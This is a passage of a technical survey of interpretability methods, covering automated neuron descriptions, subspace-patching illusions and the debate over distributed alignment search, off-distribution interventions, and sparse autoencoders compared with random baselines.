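Reading lists of each neuron's top inputs by hand takes too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In*, had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model.

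1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, marked with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers call this simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the original form of the auto-interpretability score.

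The score depends heavily on which texts researchers use in the second step. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes, explains the choice. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. A polysemantic neuron may also have no short description that covers everything it does. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes the neuron's top-ranked texts with randomly chosen ones.

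The top-and-random score measures how well a description distinguishes the neuron's strongest inputs from ordinary text. Ordinary text rarely activates the neuron, so the test includes almost no inputs that activate it weakly or moderately. If a neuron responds strongly to one thing and moderately to five others, a description of only the first can still score high.

Most descriptions still scored poorly. The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. According to GPT-4, these descriptions accounted for most of what the neurons did on their top inputs.

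Bills and colleagues also searched for directions with higher scores. They started with random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to raise its score, and repeated the process. The average score in layer 10 reached 0.718. This shows that the layer has directions whose extremes GPT-4 can describe well. It is little evidence of whether GPT-2 XL uses those directions, because the search optimized only for the score.

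The team knew of several of these limits. One member had noticed that the descriptions were too broad, and OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce it, since it only described a correlation. OpenAI also pointed out that describing a neuron's inputs doesn't explain what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences. Bills and colleagues devised a more direct test, which puts the predicted activations into the model and measures how much its output changes. It was expensive, and they mostly used the correlation score, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

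### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all the inputs that fit it and on no others. They were NLP researchers, mostly at Stanford, and published at BlackboxNLP, but they had discussed their evaluation with two members of the OpenAI team.

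Such a claim can fail through low *precision* or low *recall*. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the description. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall.

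To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, was 0.56, compared with zero for random pairings of descriptions and neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to a "Wednesday" but not to a "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions carry some information, but someone who relied on one would often be wrong. Among these 300, a higher GPT-4 score did not mean a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1), though all of them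 had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

Their standard was strict because they counted any activation above zero. A description written from a neuron's strongest inputs might fit strong activations but miss many weak ones. Weak activations matter if they affect what the model does, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's influence on the output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs, not concentrated in the highest activations.

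#### How a wrong description gets a high score

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score would rarely reflect the error. It used ten texts, five from the top of the ranking and five chosen at random, and five random texts will hardly ever include "2001".

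An example with invented counts shows that the score can miss low recall as well. Imagine a corpus of one million sentences, of which 2,000 activate a certain neuron. All of the top 20 mention the title of a song, so GPT-4 describes the neuron as "song titles". The whole corpus looks like this:

| Invented counts | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence has a song title | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
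| Sentence has no song title | 1,700 | 995,300 | 997,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The description fits all 20 of the sentences that activate the neuron most. But it fits only 300 of the 2,000 sentences that activate the neuron at all, a recall of 15%. It also fits 2,700 sentences that don't activate the neuron, so its precision is 300 out of 3,000, or 10%.

A test might use five sentences from the top 20 and five chosen at random. GPT-4 will correctly predict activity on the first five. It will be wrong about a random sentence only if that sentence is one of the 1,700 that activate the neuron without containing a song title, or one of the 2,700 that contain a song title but don't activate it. These make up 0.44% of the corpus, so the chance that at least one of the five random sentences exposes the error is 1 − (1 − 0.0044)⁵, or about 2%. Otherwise, the description will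 look excellent. Drawing test sentences from the whole list of 2,000 would expose the error almost at once.

#### Causal tests

Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron does not establish that the model uses the neuron to represent what is described. Ravichander and colleagues had found the same problem with probes. Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether models use neurons as described. For example, GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation on that prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

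They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this effect. That alone is weak evidence against a description, because hundreds of neurons may contribute to the same task. So they also changed groups of neurons, testing four concepts (numbers, verbs, expressions of time, and locations). They chose a given percentage of a layer's neurons at random, by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words.

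The neurons whose activations tracked the words had by far the largest effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had more effect than random neurons but much less than those chosen by activation. The descriptions were therefore little better than chance for deciding which neurons to edit.

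Another result is similar to those from the control tasks for probes. A probe trained on a single neuron's activation reached an F1 score of 0.60 for the neuron GPT-4 had described and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons at a time, the scores were 0.73 for neurons with similar descriptions and 0.69 for random neurons. Most of the apparent success with larger groups came from using more neurons and a trained probe rather than from the descriptions.

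Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons. Over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain "related to". A reader cannot tell whether a phrase such as "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food.

### How later studies responded

Later methods took these problems into account. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed guidelines for writing descriptions that hold for a broader set of activating contexts. It applied them to SAE latents, which it found much easier to interpret than neurons. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* described a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", so that a description can predict moderate activations as well as high ones.

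In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought the existing metrics for evaluating neuron descriptions into one mathematical framework and proposed two sanity checks for them. In *Beyond Top Activations*, they and a fourth author argued that human studies typically show raters only the highest-activating inputs, which makes the results unreliable.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, responded more directly to the BERT paper. They discussed the interpretability illusion by name and drew their 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, books and academic writing. They studied neurons that help a language model predict a particular next word, and the attention heads that activate those neurons. But they kept only the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most, and although they had GPT-4 test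 its explanations on new prompts, those also came from the top of the ranking. GPT-4's explanations of the heads scored 0.575 on average, where guessing would give 0.5, although some heads scored much higher.

In 2026, researchers still usually interpreted neurons by looking at the inputs that activated them most. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the texts that strongly activate a neuron, groups them by meaning, and describes each meaning separately. This should help with polysemantic neurons, but it cannot recover a meaning that is absent from those texts.

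#### Agents that check against human labels

Researchers have since had AI agents do the interpretation, including choosing the experiments. They often judge an agent by whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published study, which assumes the study is right. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to describe the role of each component in six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Two co-authors, Yonatan Belinkov and Jacob Andreas, were among MI's critics in NLP.

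The agent seemed to do well, but some of its disagreements with the published studies came from errors in the human labels. Earlier researchers had called one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent could not find this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label has some basis, but it comes from a study of one narrow task and does not hold for text in general, much as "song titles" did not hold for neuron 221.

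An agent can also match a published label by recalling it. When the researchers asked Claude about one of the circuits without letting it run any experiments, it listed the components and their supposed functions, so it had evidently memorized the paper. But the agent was not relying on memory alone. When the researchers mixed shuffled data into its experimental results, its accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled share went above 70%.

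Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no human label. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured how well a proposed grouping of heads matches the effects of these exchanges, on a scale from −1 to 1. Groupings by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groupings usually came between the two. The measure can show that heads belong together, but a group would get the same score with a wrong description as with the right one. They call it a proof of concept.

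### Who had seen the precedent

The BERT paper came from Google Research. Its seven authors worked closer to XAI than to the circuits community at the time, but two later co-wrote Anthropic papers, Martin Wattenberg on superposition in 2022 and Adam Pearce on tracing circuits in 2025. Been Kim is thanked in the acknowledgments of both the BERT paper and the 2017 article on feature visualization.

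They cite Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, but only for the finding that image classifiers contain neurons that respond to related inputs. The same section of that paper reports the same finding for random directions. They ran this comparison themselves and got the same result, but don't mention that the 2013 paper had already reported it.

The BERT illusion resembles the 2013 failure but is new. The main finding was that a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset, which ranking one set of images along random directions could not have revealed. The remedy, using several datasets, is also different.

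The automated descriptions are closer to a case of researchers adopting a known test late. They went wrong because a name taken from the top of one ranking may not fit other inputs, a problem documented two years earlier. Testing the names on inputs from elsewhere would have exposed many of the errors. OpenAI acknowledged the danger when it released the descriptions, and MI researchers such as Neo and colleagues later used more varied text because of it. This was only a partial remedy, since a varied corpus protects against the quirks of one dataset, but researchers who read only the top 20 texts still miss the weaker activations.

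## 2023–2025: Subspace patching that works for the wrong reason

A probe or a neuron description can be accurate even if the network does not use the information it identifies. Researchers in both communities therefore came to rely on interventions, especially activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to test neuron descriptions written by GPT-4. If changing an activation changes the output in the predicted way, the activation seems to do what the researcher claimed. In 2023, three MI researchers showed that a patch can produce the predicted output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

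### From whole components to single directions

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and researchers want to know which part of the model supplies the location. They run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations of one component, such as a layer. Then they run it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps recall locations.

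This only narrows the search to a component, which may have thousands of units, many of them polysemantic. Researchers who think of features as directions want to know which direction within the component carries the location. Subspace patching therefore overwrites only the part of the activations that lies in a chosen subspace. If h is the activation vector on the current input, h_source is the vector on the other input, and P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, then

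h_new = h + P(h_source − h)

For a single direction v of length one, P(h_source − h) equals (v · h_source − v · h)v. The patch replaces the component of h along v with the component from the other input and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding the subspace to patch. Researchers first write down a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task, with variables such as "which name came first". They then use gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, to search for a subspace that, when patched, makes the network answer as if one of those variables had changed. The usual measure of success is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

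*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) pointed out that patching along a direction v can succeed even when the network does not use v to carry the feature. For a patch to succeed, the activations' projection onto v must differ between the two inputs, and moving the activations along v must be able to change the output. Successful patches seemed to locate features because they require both properties, but v can get each property from a different component of v.

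### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. An input x produces the hidden activations h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also holds x but does not affect the output. Unit 2 is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

We now patch from a source input of 3 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out unit 3. The activation's component along v is 3/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the current input. Multiplying the difference, √2, by v gives (1, 1, 0). Adding this to h = (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), so the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3.

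| Direction patched | h after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Units 1 and 2 together, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone does nothing, but patching along v, the sum of their directions, works as well as patching unit 3. The patch along v picks up the difference between the inputs from unit 1 and changes the output through unit 2. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell v from the direction the network actually uses.

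Makelov and colleagues call a direction like unit 1 *causally disconnected*, because no change along it affects the output. They call a direction like unit 2 *dormant*, because it barely varies on real inputs but would affect the output if something moved it. The general case combines a disconnected direction d and a perpendicular dormant direction m, both of length one:

v = d cos α + m sin α

If the readings along d differ by Δ between the two inputs, the readings along v differ by Δ cos α. The patch moves the activations by that amount along v, and so by Δ cos α sin α along m. The shift along m is largest when α is 45 degrees, so the strongest misleading direction is half disconnected and half dormant. In the example, Δ is 2, so unit 2 moves by 1, and its weight of 2 raises the output from 1 to 3.

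### Where such directions occur in a language model

Each layer of a transformer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. An MLP layer expands the vector it reads into a larger set of hidden activations, then multiplies these by an output matrix to return to the original size. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix reduces 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden activations are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them have no effect downstream.

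Makelov and colleagues argue that misleading directions should be common in MLP layers. When an early component writes a feature into the residual stream and a later one reads it, any MLP layer in between also receives the feature. Its hidden activations will therefore vary with the feature, including in the dimensions that the output matrix discards. On ordinary web text in GPT-2 Small, they found that distances and angles between activations largely survived the layer's nonlinear step and the restriction to the discarded dimensions, with r² around 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first. The output matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction will always produce the signal that the later component reads. A search can then combine that direction with a discarded one that varies with the feature, even if the MLP layer plays no part in the task.

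### Experiments on names

The main test uses a task called indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small reads a text such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this task. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

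Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position of the names in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained both directions on some sentence templates and names and tested them on others. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. It averaged about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

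| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the three later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

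Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot affect the output by itself. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even split that the theory predicts. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace gave the same pattern. It reduced the preference by 62%, but by only 17% when the researchers patched the disconnected and connected parts separately.

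As a randomized baseline, they also built an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real layer's, and searched it for a direction. Replacing the real layer with the random one might have ruined the model's text, so they kept the real layer and added only the change that the patch made in the random one. The direction they found reduced the preference even more than the one in the trained layer. The effect therefore depends on where the layer is in the network, not on anything it learned.

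By contrast, removing the part of the residual stream direction that the three later heads ignore barely changed its effect. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most shifts those heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the four earlier heads wrote noticeably different values to it depending on the order of the names. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses, so the results are no reason to abandon the method.

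### Experiments on facts

Makelov and colleagues repeated the test on facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. They took 40 pairs of facts of the same kind, such as the locations of two landmarks, and searched for a direction in an MLP layer that they could patch to make the model give one landmark's location for the other. Many of the patches succeeded, but they stopped working when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. Patching the whole layer hardly affected the answers.

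These results bear on a 2022 method called ROME, which changes a fact in a language model by adding a simple matrix to one MLP layer's output weights. Its inventors first used a form of patching to find where the model stores facts. Peter Hase and colleagues then showed that the edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that, across a range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, an intervention along a single direction closely approximates a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain Hase's result. This is not a flaw in the edit, which is supposed to change the model, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the layer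 had stored the fact.

They recommend searching in the residual stream, which later layers cannot bypass, and never judging a direction by its effect on the model's output alone. A researcher who has found a direction inside an MLP layer can remove the part that doesn't affect the layer's output and patch again. The researcher can also compare how much the layer's activations on real inputs vary along each part, patch the whole layer, and find which components write to the direction and which read from it.

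### The reply from the developers of DAS

Makelov and colleagues had first presented the argument in a 2023 post on LessWrong. In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that directions like the one in the MLP layer will be common but rejected the word "illusion". They considered such directions a feature of the geometry of activations that a good method ought to find.

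They tried removing the disconnected part of the direction in the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder from 3 into 1 gives an output of 1.4, only 20% of the full effect, so this test would reject the right direction.

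That result depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues didn't rescale it, although the formula for subspace patching requires a vector of length one. Rescaling it to length one gives h = (1, 0.8, 1.4) and an output of 3, so unit 3 passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 1.8, which is better than unit 3. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but working through the patch shows the opposite. The removal test cannot separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues were right that the test isn't sufficient alone. In GPT-2 Small, the case also relies on the whole-layer patch and the random weights.

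They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 Small was weak. They took an interchange accuracy of 4.2% to mean that DAS had found nothing in the MLP layer, since they routinely saw much higher values, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They objected that a large reduction in preference may not matter. If a model favours one name with a probability of 0.505, a drop to 0.5025 reduces that preference by about 50% but doesn't change the answer.

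This is a valid criticism of the measure, but the example does not resemble the experiment. GPT-2 Small began with odds of about 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of the preference would reduce them to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that several components signal name position, so one alone will rarely change the answer, though three with effects of this size would. Still, someone using interchange accuracy would have discarded this direction, so the result is weak evidence that the illusion would have fooled a careful user of DAS.

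The experiments on facts seemed to find much stronger effects, but Wu and colleagues objected that Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. DAS therefore needed only to make the model return one particular answer. Many directions could do that, and they would probably not work for other facts. A proper test would train each direction on many examples and evaluate it on new ones. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments on names, which used new names and templates.

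Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the names task and largely agreed with Makelov and colleagues about where the information was. Interchange accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer. They traced the signal mainly to the attention heads in layer 8, as expected from the published circuit.

#### What the disagreement comes down to

The teams still disagreed about how to describe a direction like v. The three-unit network's output can also be correctly described as the sum of three contributions: x from the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, −x from the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, and x from unit 3. On every natural input, the first two contributions cancel. A patch along v changes only one of them, so the output changes. Described this way, v carries the input as much as unit 3 does. Wu and colleagues concluded that the network has more than one valid explanation, and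 Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy example.

Makelov and colleagues thought cancellation was the less likely explanation in a trained language model. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly would be strange, though some whole attention heads partly oppose others. They argued that cancellation would require such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, yet circuits tend to use few of a model's components. The random layer is probably the best evidence against cancellation, because training could not have put a pair of cancelling signals there. But they conceded that they had no definition of the true explanation, and that their argument assumes attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. If researchers can freely mix activations from different layers, it becomes hard to call any direction illusory.

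Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a researcher claims. Both teams could accept that patching along the direction in the MLP layer shifts the answer. The experiments cast doubt on the stronger claim that GPT-2 Small uses this layer to keep track of which name came first.

### Activations that do not occur naturally

In the three-unit network, every activation that a real input produces has the form (x, 0, x). Whole-layer patches stay within this set. Wu and colleagues wrote that patches in general do this, but subspace patches can leave the set. The patch along v gives (2, 1, 1), and even the correct patch of unit 3 gives (1, 0, 3). Since good and bad patches can both leave the set, researchers need to know when doing so does harm.

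In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how patching can produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input's activation is at (r, 0) and another's is at (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes ensures that patching coordinates never produces a point outside the shape.

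Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two classes of input, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and DAS. They mention other experiments that deliberately go further, with patches that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

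They call such a shift *harmless* if later layers ignore it and *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a small network classifies inputs as A or B, and one hidden unit is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is above zero, which never happens on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the sum to 0.5. The unit becomes active and by itself makes the network choose class A, which would appear to confirm that the average difference captures how the network separates the classes.

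Whether a shift does harm also depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the network's output is harmless to a claim about that output but may matter to a claim about the next layer. A patch can also look safe on the inputs tested but change the network's behaviour on others, and nobody can test every input. Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and this paper, which treats dormant pathways as a real threat to some conclusions.

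Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the relevant variables. In a language model, a small penalty moved patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, using the penalty as the only objective cut the distance from natural activations along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy slightly above 0.99 either way. The researchers warn that keeping activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

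#### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign that a patch works through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to models with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' behaviour did not change, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches relied on them. On a task that involved continuing a sentence about, say, a king with "he" or "she", nearest-neighbour distance did worse than guessing at identifying which successful patches had worked through a planted pathway. Those patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful patches.

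When DAS searched a model with planted pathways that were visible in the behaviour of individual units, between 81% and 100% of its successful patches on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways. One would expect this from a method that optimizes only for the right output, but it doesn't show how often such pathways occur in unmodified models.

Liu and Chen limited later units to the range of values they take in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the patching effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, subject–verb agreement, when the researchers barred DAS from the directions it would normally use. Their check was unreliable for planted pathways that kept every unit within its natural range, so the low figures do not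 rule out such pathways.

Liu and Chen also do not settle the original dispute, because they patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions, and not the hidden activations of MLP layers. The low illusion rates in GPT-2 and Pythia fit the advice to search in the residual stream, but provide little evidence about how often a search inside an MLP layer would mislead.

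### Unused information, unnatural states and random weights

Both halves of the misleading direction repeat failures from the older literature. The disconnected half holds information that the network does not use, like the verb tense that Ravichander and colleagues recovered from their networks. The patch also puts the network in a state that it does not reach on real inputs, a problem that Hooker and colleagues had tried to address when they deleted pixels.

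The combination is new, because intervening was supposed to fix the probing problem. Elazar and colleagues had removed a property from a model's activations to see whether the model needed it. Doing the same with v in the three-unit network turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x) and makes the output zero for every x, which wrongly suggests that the network depends on v. Comparing v with random directions would not necessarily help, because a random direction usually has little effect in a large network, so v would still look special.

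The off-distribution problem also differs here, because deleting pixels could only make a network fail, whereas an unnatural activation can produce exactly the answer the hypothesis predicts. The closest precedents are the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to behave differently on artificial inputs and the fooling circuits of Geirhos and colleagues. Those researchers had to alter or train a model on purpose, but the pathway in GPT-2 Small already existed.

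Weight randomization, the 2018 test for saliency maps, comes closest to exposing the error, but Makelov and colleagues had to modify it. They searched a random layer for a new direction and added only that direction's effect to an intact model. Their other remedies, such as removing the disconnected part, have no counterpart in the work on saliency maps. This failure is new, but it resembles the older ones more closely than the misleading feature visualizations did. Later researchers ran causal methods on networks whose weights were all random.

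Makelov and colleagues cite the BERT study and Adebayo and colleagues as earlier interpretability illusions, and note that the fooling circuits resemble their own result. They do not cite the control task for probes, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, *Amnesic Probing* or the work on deleting pixels. Wu and colleagues do cite *Amnesic Probing*, but only in a list of related methods. Grant and colleagues draw on XAI research on counterfactual explanations, some of which keeps altered inputs close to real data. Liu and Chen mention that attribution methods which alter the input have a similar off-distribution problem.

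The two communities were in touch despite the missing references. NLP researchers had developed DAS, and MI researchers found the weakness in it, which reverses the usual complaint about reinvention. Makelov and two colleagues thanked Geiger for challenging their framing and helping to write parts of their paper, and all three gave feedback on his team's reply.

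## 2023–2026: Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

Subspace patching tests one direction at a time, and researchers must decide in advance what it should represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for thousands of directions at once, without a hypothesis about any of them. Researchers judge the results by indirect scores. Between 2023 and 2026, three teams compared those scores with random baselines and found that several changed surprisingly little when learned weights were replaced with random ones.

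### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each latent is:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are vectors of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each latent i has its own direction dᵢ, of length one. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize the average, over many activation vectors, of

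‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can describe the same activation in many ways. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the sum unchanged. An SAE could therefore reconstruct an activation equal to d₁ perfectly with the strengths (1 + a, a, a), where a is zero or any positive number. The penalty is λ(1 + 3a), which is smallest when a is zero, so training favours the description that uses one latent.

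Researchers hope that the sparsest description of a network's activations is also the one the network uses. The autoencoder's training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them.

Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn the threshold above which a latent becomes active, and Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in a hierarchy. The average number of active latents per input is called L0.

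Researchers commonly use four measures of an SAE's quality.

- *Explained variance* is 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²), where x̄ is the average activation vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering x̄ scores 0.
- The *auto-interpretability score* often comes from cheaper tests than the simulation that OpenAI used for neurons. A language model reads a latent's description and decides which texts activate the latent (detection), or which highlighted words in a text do (fuzzing).
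- *Sparse probing* picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a linear probe on that latent alone. Guessing would give 0.5.
- *Causal editing* replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts survive, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

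### Anthropic's shuffled transformer

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) conducted one of the earliest studies to apply SAEs to a language model, a one-layer transformer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the model's 512 MLP neurons and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. Some latents were very specific. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent.

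The Anthropic team also tried to avoid the mistake of judging neurons by the inputs that activated them most. They drew examples from every level of activation, both for a human rater and for auto-interpretability scoring by Claude. The rater did not know whether an example came from a neuron or a latent. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 with this rater, and the median sample from a latent scored 12 out of 14.

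A latent might score well even if it reflects only patterns in the text, because activations depend on both the text and the model. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the resulting network. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

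Their scores were less clear-cut. Human ratings favoured the trained transformer, as did a test in which Claude used each latent's description to predict which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The median score on that test was 0.74 for the trained transformer and 0.5, the level of chance, for the shuffled one. But the median auto-interpretability score was higher for the shuffled transformer. Heap and colleagues later described the study's auto-interpretability scores as discriminating effectively between the two, which does not match that result.

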